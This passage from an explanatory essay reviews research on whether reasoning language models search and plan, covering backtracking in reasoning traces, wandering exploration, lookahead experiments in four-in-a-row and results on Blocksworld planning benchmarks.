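A restart meets the criteria for alternatives and backtracking, but it can be wasteful. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, a model that restarts has to write out again the first seven steps, which a model that branches could keep. Gemini's second solution came after a correct first one, so it is closer to a check than to an alternative.

Xiang and colleagues also ran a real Monte Carlo tree search on the same problem, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their program scored each partial solution by sampling 128 completions and calculating the fraction that reached the right answer. One such tree could take up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. Written out in order, the search contained a lot of backtracking and repetition. It even backtracked from partial solutions with a score of 1.0, probably because the algorithm rewards exploration. A best-first search loosely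 based on A* produced a tidier record.

Because o1's trace resembled the tree search, the researchers guessed that o1's training data had included written-out searches. They didn't claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. They compared the traces by eye on one problem, which is weak evidence even for that guess, particularly since R1 learned to backtrack without any tree search. But the comparison does show that repetition and abrupt jumps aren't evidence against a trace being a search, because the tree search had plenty of both.

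### Going back over old ideas

R1 often repeats itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) presents a scheme for dividing R1's reasoning traces into stages, which GPT-4o applied to 400 traces. R1 first restates the problem, then breaks it into parts and reaches an interim answer. It then goes through cycles of reconsideration. In some long cycles, it follows a new approach through to an answer. In shorter ones, it either drops a new idea before finishing it or re-examines an earlier one, and the paper calls this re-examination rumination.

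In one question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. R1 quickly gets a total of 3 bolts. It then reconsiders three times what "half that much" refers to, and gets 3 each time.

A harder problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit at a round table if 3 of them want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then tries holding one person's seat fixed, makes a mistake and gets 240. It goes back and forth between these approaches, reaching 240 again in its 13th cycle and 480 in its 20th. These approaches are real alternatives because they set up the problem differently, and R1 compares their results. But the comparison shows only that two answers disagree, and R1's scoring isn't good enough to settle which one is right.

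Poor scoring may explain why R1's longest traces do badly. *Thoughtology* sampled 50 traces for each of 30 AIME problems and found that, on many problems, accuracy rose with trace length and then fell. It suggests that R1 may either start in a wrong direction and keep trying until it gives up, or find the correct solution, wrongly reject it and answer something else. On easy school problems, *Thoughtology* could cut the number of tokens nearly in half with little loss of accuracy, which means that much of R1's reconsidering on those problems wasn't needed for the answer.

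Backtracking by itself is nearly universal. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces by the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, rated its confidence that each line was a backtrack. At a moderately low confidence threshold, 93% to 96% of correct traces and almost all wrong ones contained at least one backtrack.

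Timing separated correct traces from wrong ones better. On the 2024 problems, the first such backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Backtracks made up 4% to 5% of the lines in the last twentieth of correct traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks, averaging 4.7 against 1.8. The researchers read late clusters as a sign of instability, but they could equally be a sign of unsuccessful search, because a depth-first search also keeps backtracking until it finds a solution.

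### Wandering

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models don't explore systematically. They describe a problem much as the textbooks do. An exploration is systematic if it has three properties:

- Validity: every step is a move that the problem allows.
- Effectiveness: it reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: it includes no state that it could leave out without losing a goal, losing a dead end or making the sequence invalid.

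Lu and colleagues found many ways models fall short of this. A model may explore a state the rules forbid, for instance by using a number twice in the Game of 24. It may skip part of the space, backtrack to the wrong place, or revisit states it has already tried, sometimes in an endless loop. It can also make evaluation errors, such as miscalculating, working from an out-of-date state, or giving a conclusion that doesn't match its own trace.

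One of the puzzles was again 2, 8, 12 and 13. One model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 repeatedly before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. Another model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

They use a simple model to argue that wandering gets much worse as problems get deeper. Imagine a tree in which each point has two branches, with $d$ levels of decisions and $m$ solutions among its $2^d$ endpoints. An explorer with plenty of time goes through the tree, but at each decision it may overlook a branch and everything below it. If $q$ is the probability that it doesn't, the probability of finding at least one solution is

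$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

An explorer finds any one solution with probability $q^{d-1}$, so it misses that solution with probability $1 - q^{d-1}$ and misses all $m$ solutions with probability $(1 - q^{d-1})^m$. With $q = 0.95$ and a single solution, $p$ is about 0.63 at depth 10 and 0.08 at depth 50. With five solutions, it is 0.99 at depth 10 and 0.34 at depth 50. A careless explorer could therefore score very well on a benchmark of short problems with many solutions.

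The exact numbers depend on some doubtful assumptions. Lu and colleagues define $1 - q$ as the probability of omitting one of the two branches. If both branches are equally likely to be omitted, only half of omissions remove the one that matters. The chance of keeping that branch is then 0.975 instead of 0.95, and $p$ at depth 50 rises from 0.08 to 0.29.

The formula also assumes that omissions are independent and equally likely at every decision. Suppose instead that half of all traces always keep the right branch, while the other half keep it 90% of the time at each decision. The average is still 0.95, but $p$ at depth 50 is now about 0.50, because the first half always succeed. The late clusters that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found suggest that problems are unevenly spread across real traces in roughly this way, with some going badly wrong and others hardly at all. This evidence is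 indirect, since backtracking isn't the same as overlooking a branch.

Assuming independence can also make the formula too optimistic. If all five solutions lie close together in the tree, a single early omission loses all of them, so having five is little better than having one.

The explorer in the formula also gets no second chance at a branch it has overlooked. Real models revisit parts of the search they have already covered, which can help if they overlook different things each time. Ten independent passes at depth 50 would raise the chance of success from 0.08 to 0.57. So a return that counts as unnecessary in a perfect search can be a sensible precaution for a model that makes mistakes. It doesn't help if the model repeats the same mistake each time, as R1 may have done with its 240.

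The experiments don't depend on the formula. Lu and colleagues asked six models, the most advanced of which was OpenAI's o3, to list all the distinct orderings of a set of items. As the number of orderings grew, the share that each model found eventually fell, and it fell sooner for the smaller models. Part of the decline could be because models ran out of space, since the three smallest were limited to 32,768 tokens.

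Accuracy can fall just as steeply when a model has to find only one solution. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 21 kinds of logic puzzle. GPT-5 solved 84% of the trivial puzzles and 6% of those that are hard for people. Kimi K2 fell from 77% to 1%, although it wrote nearly six times as many tokens on the hard puzzles. Lu and colleagues predict this kind of collapse, but it could have causes other than overlooked branches. Stronger models have also appeared since.

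Reasoning models may be searching even if they wander. The three properties describe a good search, and some clear cases of search don't have all three. A program that tries every way of combining 1, 1, 1 and 1 and reports that none makes 24 is searching, but it reaches no goal, so its exploration is not effective and therefore not systematic. A* can fall short on necessity, because the places it visits on a route that it leaves before reaching a dead end seem unnecessary. None of the definitions of search compared earlier requires it to be thorough or economical, so a model that overlooks half the options but compares the rest is still searching, even though it searches badly.

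### Learning from written-out searches

Researchers can also train a model on text that is known to record a search. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search*, trained language models on the steps of search algorithms written out in order, including wrong turns. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, used this approach to test whether backtracking helps.

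Researchers ran a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning to an untried option, on 500,000 Countdown puzzles, and it solved 57% of them. They trained one small model on the full record of these searches and a second model on only the correct solutions the search found. In the test, the first model wrote one long search for each puzzle. The second wrote many short answers independently, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. With equal computation, the second model solved more puzzles.

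The backtracking model did better on Sudoku, the opposite of the earlier result, even though the puzzles were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to search depth. A Sudoku search has a level for every empty cell, while a Countdown search with four numbers has only three. The Sudoku training examples were also much better, because the program that produced them solved 98% of its puzzles.

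The backtracking model for Countdown imitated the depth-first search in its training text too closely. It tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where the search had made more, and bigger versions did no better. It also wrote too much. A new model trained on the same searches with one step cut from each performed about as well as the model that wrote short answers, so it could apparently do that step without writing it down.

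After further reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with its teacher's 57%, and the set of puzzles it solved resembled the teacher's less than before. The other model got better at answering correctly on the first try, but its answers became less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

The depth-first program clearly searches, even though it fails on 43% of its puzzles, so success can't be one of the criteria. But a model that imitates such a program learns to make mistakes as well as to correct them, as Qin and colleagues point out. Unlike the program, it may take a wrong turn because wrong turns were common in the training text, and not because it was trying out an option. The same worry applies to the released R1, which learned partly from prepared examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning should weaken the imitation, since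 a copied mistake earns no reward.

### Newer models

Berdoz and colleagues also turned traces into graphs, in which each node is a single claim about the puzzle and arrows run from premises to conclusions. They then used software to check the claims against the puzzle. Two of their graphs show traces by Qwen3 235B on the same puzzle. The model solves it in both, but one trace is scattered over many claims while the other goes fairly directly to the solution. How much a model searches can therefore vary from one trace to the next.

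In newer open models, success is associated with more exploring and checking. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) separates the parts of a trace that work along a chosen path from everything else, such as exploring or verifying. Everything else made up a larger share of correct traces than of incorrect ones. The shares were 53% against 48% for DeepSeek V4, 80% against 67% for GLM, and 80% against 41% for Kimi. One incorrect DeepSeek trace ran to 94,254 tokens, and most of its extra length came from pursuing a path. This suggests that a trace can fail by changing course too little as well as too much.

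The strongest models may instead be branching and backtracking less. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that GPT-6 Astra does both much less than other recent models on competition mathematics, though they caution that the text they analysed may not be its genuine reasoning. If the finding holds, Astra may be searching less because its first ideas are better, or it may be doing some of the searching without writing it down. Qin and colleagues' small model could already leave out a step, and models that reason without writing anything can also backtrack. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in one such model, 32% of runs settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another.

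## Does looking ahead change what the model chooses?

A model that writes "if I play here, my opponent will block there" has looked ahead, at least in its written reasoning, but it may still choose its move for some other reason. Lookahead and decisive use are therefore separate criteria. A good score on a planning benchmark doesn't show that a model meets both, because the score depends only on the final plan.

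Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had language models play a board game, turned the reasoning before each move into a search tree, and checked how much of the tree was needed to predict the move. Then they deleted parts of the reasoning to see whether the move changed. They conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but fail to act on it. That conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence.

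### The tournament

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first player to get four in a line in any direction wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. Psychologists had already modelled how people play this game, and language models are less likely to have memorised it than chess or Go.

Chen and colleagues had 27 models play each other, with four games per pair, for a total of 1,404 games. They couldn't get the full reasoning for 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the analysis covers 9,696 traces from the other 14. Most of these 14 are reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, but a few are conventional.

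GPT-5 then read each trace and listed every move the player had explicitly considered. The player's candidate moves are at depth 1 of the resulting tree, the opponent's replies at depth 2, the player's answers to those at depth 3, and so on. Each level is one ply, meaning one move by one player. If a trace weighs two moves and mentions two possible replies to one of them, the tree has two branches, and one of them splits in two.

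The extraction seems reliable. A person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand, and GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. When the trees differed, it was typically by a single move.

### How far ahead the traces look

Most of the trees are wide and shallow. The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies across the models and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 for individual models. The 140 hand-transcribed traces averaged 5.7 candidate moves, 1.3 replies and 1.2 moves beyond that, so the models usually wrote down no reply to most of the moves they considered.

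Models that wrote bigger trees won more often. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B also wrote bigger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. When Chen and colleagues used both depth and breadth to predict win rate, only breadth (the number of candidate moves) was a significant predictor. But this comparison has at most 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so it can't separate the two very well.

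Human players appear to look much further ahead. Chen and colleagues compare the 1.78 plies with an estimate of 4 to 6 from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Those researchers inferred planning depth from the players' moves, not from anything the players said or wrote. They fitted a search program to each person's moves and took the length of the best line in the program's tree as that person's planning depth.

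Van Opheusden and colleagues treat their estimate of 4 to 6 for people's planning depth with caution. It contradicts what players told them informally, and earlier studies found lower numbers. Their program plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimated depth fell. A written trace is more like a player's own account than a fitted estimate, so the real gap between models and people may be smaller than the difference between 1.78 and 4 to 6 suggests.

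Chen and colleagues also say that human expertise rests primarily on deeper search, a stronger claim than the earlier work by van Opheusden and colleagues supports. In that work, 30 people gained about 90 points of Elo, a rating of playing strength, over five practice sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

Reasoning traces on Go problems also suggest that depth alone doesn't help much. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) extracted trees from models' reasoning about life-and-death problems, in which a player must save or capture a group of stones. On the easy problems, Qwen3-VL-235B reached an average depth of 5.1 but found the right first move only 16% of the time when it had no list of options. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 3.9 and found the right move 65% of the time, though its tree comes from a summary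 of its reasoning. (These depths seem to count the closing verdict as a level.) Stronger models differed mainly in that they found the right candidate move early and kept working on it. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether the lookahead determined the choice.

### From a tree to a move

To find out which parts of a tree matter, Chen and colleagues needed rules that turn a tree into a predicted move. Each rule starts from a formula $h(s)$ that scores a board position $s$. The formula counts patterns for both sides, such as two or three pieces in a line that could still become four, and favours pieces near the centre. The researchers fitted the weight of each pattern to each language model's moves.

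The standard way to use a game tree is minimax backup, which assumes that both players will do what is best for themselves. A program scores the positions at the ends of the tree and passes the scores up, one level at a time. It passes up the highest score when the player is to move and the lowest when the opponent is, since the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

Suppose a trace considers two moves. After move A the position looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply leaves only 1. After move B the position looks worth 3, and the opponent's best reply still leaves 3. Chen and colleagues compared four rules, which they call models:

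- The full-tree rule applies minimax backup to everything in the trace. It values A at 1 and B at 3, so it picks B.
- The myopic rule scores the positions immediately after the candidate moves and ignores everything deeper. It values A at 5 and B at 3, so it picks A.
- The discount rule mixes the two, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions.
- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move on the board.

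For a position where the opponent is to move, and where $s'$ stands for the positions that the written replies lead to, the discount rule gives

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

This makes A worth $5(1-\gamma) + 1\gamma = 5 - 4\gamma$, while B is worth 3 for any $\gamma$. The two are equal when $\gamma = 1/2$, so the rule selects A when $\gamma$ is below 1/2 and B when it is above.

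The rules predict probabilities to allow for a model sometimes playing a move with a lower value. The probability of a move is $e^{V}$ for that move divided by the sum of $e^{V}$ over all the candidates. In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives B a probability of 88%. Each move the model actually plays is therefore evidence for one rule over the other, and this evidence accumulates over thousands of moves.

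### Which rule fits

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted weight $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. Chen and colleagues also simulated players that followed one rule or the other, and for 12 of the 13 models their fitting procedure identified the correct rule whichever one the players followed.

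Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a more generic scoring formula, in case the original one favoured shallow evaluation. The myopic rule still fitted best, and $\gamma$ was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. They call these values small, but in the example above, a $\gamma$ of 0.44 would lower the probability of A from 88% to 56%. That value came from GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting, so at least for that model, whether looking ahead appears to change its choices depends on how the researchers score positions.

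A bigger problem is that the trees are uneven. Suppose two moves both look worth 5, but the trace includes replies to only one of them, and the worst reply leaves 3. The full-tree rule ranks the other move higher because its score is still 5, though a sensible player might well prefer the move it had checked. If models look furthest into the moves they are inclined to play, the full-tree rule will often predict the wrong move, even when the lookahead mattered. One of the fitted parameters changes how much the threats of the side to move count, and it might absorb some of this effect. The simulations don't rule out the problem, because each simulated player followed one of the two rules exactly, and none used lookahead as a safety check on a favourite move.

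All the rules that used the tree predicted the model's moves better than the no-tree rule, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the traces carry information about the choice. Part of that advantage is automatic, because they left out turns on which the chosen move didn't appear in the tree. The tree-based rules therefore pick from a short list that always contains the chosen move, while the no-tree rule picks from every empty square.

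The myopic rule still looks one step ahead, because it scores the position that a move would lead to. The scoring formula also counts the opponent's open lines of three, which are threats to win on the next turn, so a player can recognise such a threat without imagining the reply. Models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often. If the myopic rule describes these models correctly, they score the positions one move ahead, compare them and choose by the score, but they don't use deeper lookahead.

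### Deleting the lookahead

Fitted rules can only show that moves and trees are correlated. To test whether the text affects the move, Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph with the candidate move it was about and the depth of any imagined moves. The researchers always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final choice, so that the model couldn't repeat it. They then gave each model its shortened trace, marked the reasoning as finished, and had the model write a move.

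The table shows how often the new move differed from the original one, with one figure for each of the three models.

| What the edited trace leaves out | Edit to the chosen move's branch | Edit to the largest unchosen branch |
|---|---|---|
| The whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The branch, except paragraphs imagining only depth-1 moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
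| The branch, except paragraphs imagining only depth-1 or only depth-2 moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the announcement changed the move on 0.0% to 2.1% of turns.

When everything about the chosen move was removed from the reasoning, the models often played a different one, which is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the move. They still kept the original move on 40% to 68% of turns. They may have found it again from the remaining text, which included the opening paragraphs where a model scans the board for threats. Or they may settle on many moves before writing anything.

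Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs was almost enough to bring back the original choice. Restoring the paragraphs about replies lowered the rate at which the choice changed by at most another 2.1 percentage points. Paragraphs that mix several depths were never restored, but they can't explain much of the change, since the rate was 4.5% or less without them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice.

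However, a depth-1 paragraph can contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking deeper. The labelling instructions have a category for paragraphs that close a branch with a verdict, such as "X looks strong/weak because...". If the verdict names no move except the candidate, the paragraph counts as depth 1. For example, a trace might follow a move through three replies and end with "So (2,4) is safe." Once the model has written that sentence, it no longer needs the three replies. If deleting them doesn't change the model's choice, that doesn't show that looking ahead had no effect, because the model used them to reach the verdict.

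Lookahead can also matter even if it rarely changes the choice. On most turns it probably confirms the move that already looked best, and deleting it there wouldn't change even a perfect planner's choice. In the example with A and B, the useful lookahead is the reply that ruins A, which is in the branch the player rejects. In a control that partly covers this case, Chen and colleagues cut the largest unchosen branch down to its depth-1 paragraphs, and the models rarely switched moves. But those paragraphs might still contain a verdict such as "A is too risky", and the figures are averages over all the turns tested. A sharper test would delete both the lookahead and the verdicts, and only on turns like the 512 where only the full-tree rule predicted the move.

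The models couldn't have written out the missing lookahead again, because the reasoning was closed and they had at most 64 tokens for the answer. They might have redone it in their activations. Xu et al. (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained detectors on models' internal states and found that precise planning there extends only a short way ahead, but seeing one reply ahead in a small game may not require much foresight.

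*Thought Anchors* (2025) points out that closing the reasoning and forcing an answer can hide the importance of an earlier step when the answer also depends on something the model would have written later. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the model cannot reconsider, even if a missing reply would have led it to do so.

Small effects are also common when researchers edit traces. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step often has no measurable effect. Chen and colleagues removed larger pieces, but the group of paragraphs that imagine only replies may not be very large. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting sentences the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects on its decisions. The effects were larger when the researchers had the model generate many continuations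 and picked those with the meaning they wanted.

The same method would work for four-in-a-row. An experimenter could stop a trace just before it considers the opponent's reply to a move, let the model continue a hundred times, and separate the continuations that find a strong reply from those that miss it. If the model plays the move equally often in both groups, the lookahead isn't affecting its choice. The verdicts would stay in the trace, and the experimenter could still tell whether the lookahead had changed them.

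The experiment covers one small game and 14 models from 2025 or earlier, all with public weights except Qwen3-Max. Chen and colleagues had no full reasoning traces from proprietary OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, so the strongest models could use their lookahead differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply to it.

### Why write lookahead and not use it?

If the models do ignore their deeper lookahead, it may be because they have trouble passing values back up a tree. The network has to find the right positions scattered through a long text, compare them and connect the result to the right first move. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on earlier text, may fail at this.

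Other work suggests that training or a better layout of the reasoning steps can help. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out a search tree as text. They report that search-based planning can make models significantly stronger at chess and other games. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) improved models' reasoning by marking which earlier step each new step continues.

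The models might also have learned a different method that works well enough, such as looking for obvious threats. This would fit the finding that the more successful models give more attention to the opponent's threats.

Ignoring distant positions can be sensible. If a model updates the board correctly for 90% of imagined moves, its picture of the board will be right only about 66% of the time after four moves. A choice based on that picture could be worse than one based on the next position alone. Small models can have trouble even with the board in front of them. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when it was shown the board as a grid of text characters instead of a description in words. Keeping track of an imagined board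 is presumably harder.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may write lookahead it doesn't rely on because it has no reason to leave it out. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* that people new to a game also search shallowly, but thinking takes them effort, so they have a reason not to imagine positions that won't affect their decision. Training doesn't discourage a language model from writing extra text unless it penalises length. A habit of writing "then they play..." could therefore survive training even if it doesn't help, just as "wait" might.

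Chen and colleagues propose training that explicitly rewards a model for using deep lookahead. They hope this will make models better at planning and their traces easier to monitor. The training would also bring models closer to the thorough planners in the danger argument.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. If models ignore distant positions because they can't predict them reliably, then showing them the correct board after every imagined move should make them give those positions more weight. If the difficulty lies in passing values back through a long text, correct boards alone should make little difference.

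## Does solving planning problems show that a model searches?

The four-in-a-row experiment was designed to test how models choose their moves. Most planning tests measure only how often a model succeeds, by running a checker on the plans it writes and counting the valid ones. These scores don't show whether the model searched, because it could search badly and fail, or succeed every time by following a fixed recipe without comparing options. This applies both to the low scores that used to be the main evidence that language models can't plan and to today's high scores, which seem to show that they can.

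### The claim that language models can't plan

Many of these tests use Blocksworld, a toy problem with a long history in planning research. Blocks are stacked on a table, and the goal is a new arrangement, such as the red block on the blue one. Each step of a plan moves one block, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved about 34%, and its average across several kinds of planning problem was about 12%. The researchers then disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects. This makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches using only the formal rules, but GPT-4's success rate fell below 10%. They concluded that it relied mostly on pattern matching, and remarked that language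 models cannot do combinatorial search.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans, and that they succeed through "approximate retrieval" of plans from the training text. They reasoned that a network can't be reasoning in a principled way if it does the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. In their graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them, and it did worse when it criticised its own attempts because it rejected correct ones.

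The argument about computation is weaker for reasoning models, which can write more tokens for harder problems. Low scores don't rule out search, since even a program that only searches, like the one Qin and colleagues used, can fail often. The effect of renaming is better evidence that models don't search, since a search that follows the rules correctly shouldn't depend on names. But a model that searches in words might make more mistakes when the names are meaningless.

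### Matching the classical planners

OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models. Within days of its release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that a preview version solved 97.8% of the 600 problems. It solved 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% with a new disguise made of random strings. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and required plans of at least 20 steps.

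A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models on 360 newly generated tasks from eight domains, some with hundreds of objects. The models had one attempt per task and no tools. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, while LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 204 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, GPT-5's total fell to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 155 to 146. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. If planning means producing valid plans, some language models can now plan.

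LAMA gets its plans by searching, so it's tempting to infer from the nearly equal totals that GPT-5 searches about as well. The results for individual domains, each with 45 tasks, make this doubtful:

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners, then tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
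| Blocksworld | Rearrange towers of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto goal squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |

In the Spanner domain, a worker can simply pick up every spanner on the way to the gate. Researchers call such a rule a general policy if it solves every problem in the domain. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) notes that a nearly perfect policy can make search unnecessary, but that a compact policy of this kind is hard or impossible to learn in some domains, such as Sokoban. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

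So GPT-5 did far better than the search program LAMA where a simple recipe works, and somewhat worse in a domain that seems to need search. But in an elevator domain, where delivering passengers one at a time always works, LAMA solved all 45 tasks and GPT-5 solved only 35. Some of those plans run to more than a thousand steps, so a model has many chances to make a mistake. GPT-5's 15 Sokoban solutions are also hard to explain by a recipe alone, although some of the tasks had very few boxes.

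### Optimal plans with a hundred goal blocks

A valid plan can be much longer than necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. In most of the paper's Blocksworld problems, the goal is to build one tower from a set of goal blocks, which start in different towers with other blocks on top of them. Moving a block takes two actions, lifting it and setting it down.

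This makes the cost of the shortest plan easy to calculate. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of goal blocks and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of goal block $b$, then

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

The first term counts the actions needed to move every covering block to the table. The second counts the actions needed to stack every goal block except the lowest, which stays where it is. One small problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

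The Harvest series has 43 problems, each with 4 to 207 towers and one goal block per tower. Gemini 3 Pro wrote valid plans for 14 of them, and 9 of those plans were optimal. Its largest optimal plan stacked 104 goal blocks in 766 actions. LAMA solved only the five easiest problems, which had up to 24 goal blocks, and used 284 actions on a problem that can be solved in 188. A version of A* that guarantees shortest plans solved none.

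Both classical programs had only 60 seconds per problem, a small fraction of the time that Corrêa and colleagues allowed LAMA. The claim that Gemini tracks the optimum "with near-perfect precision" is also too generous for Harvest, where it failed on most problems and 5 of its 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, including one that took 456 actions instead of 268. Even so, Gemini wrote 766 correct actions in a row, which is remarkable given that its predecessors couldn't reliably rearrange five blocks.

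### Searching or following a recipe

For the problem with blocks 3 and 16, Bohnet and colleagues print the summary of Gemini's reasoning that Google makes available. The model looks up what is on block 3, then what is on that block, and so on until it has listed all seven, and does the same for block 16. It then decides to clear block 3, clear block 16 and put one on the other, and checks the plan for typos and missed blocks. The summary includes no alternative plans or mistaken steps, though it could have left them out.

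The paper describes this as running a search algorithm in the context window, specifically a depth-first traversal of each tower. But at most one block sits directly on any other, so the traversal never has to choose between branches. The model looks up facts that the prompt gives in scrambled order. This takes several dependent steps, but it isn't a search among possible plans.

The amount of reasoning fits this reading. Gemini wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, however large the problem was. If it had been trying out many alternatives, the number of tokens would probably have risen faster than the length of the plan. This isn't conclusive, because A* with a perfect estimate would also go straight to the goal. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish simulating the state of the blocks from writing out a fixed script such as "unstack all". They favour simulation, but say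 in a footnote that they can't rule out that the model was repeatedly applying a pattern.

Blocksworld has a recipe good enough to explain the optimal plans. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. They traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to be moved to the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block may resolve several at once, and it's hard to work out which blocks to move first.

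When a Blocksworld problem has no deadlocks, a program can always find a shortest plan with a simple rule. It picks any uncovered block that is in the wrong position and moves it to its final position if it can go straight there, or to the table if the goal doesn't say what it should stand on. The Harvest problems have no deadlocks, because a deadlock needs one goal block to start out above another and each tower has only one goal block. A program could therefore write all 766 actions without comparing two plans. *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world* (Slaney and Thiebaux) reports that specialised programs like this find near-optimal plans for ten thousand blocks in a second. LAMA and A* fail where these programs succeed because they are built for planning problems in general, so they have to search for moves that a specialised program gets from a fixed rule.

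Bohnet and colleagues also tested a variant, Interleaved Harvest, that puts two goal blocks in each starting tower. The shortest plan places many of the upper goal blocks directly on the new tower while uncovering the lower ones. Gemini wrote valid plans for 18 of 50 problems, about the same share as before, but only 5 of those plans were optimal (10% of problems, compared with 21% in the standard series). The researchers conclude that Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

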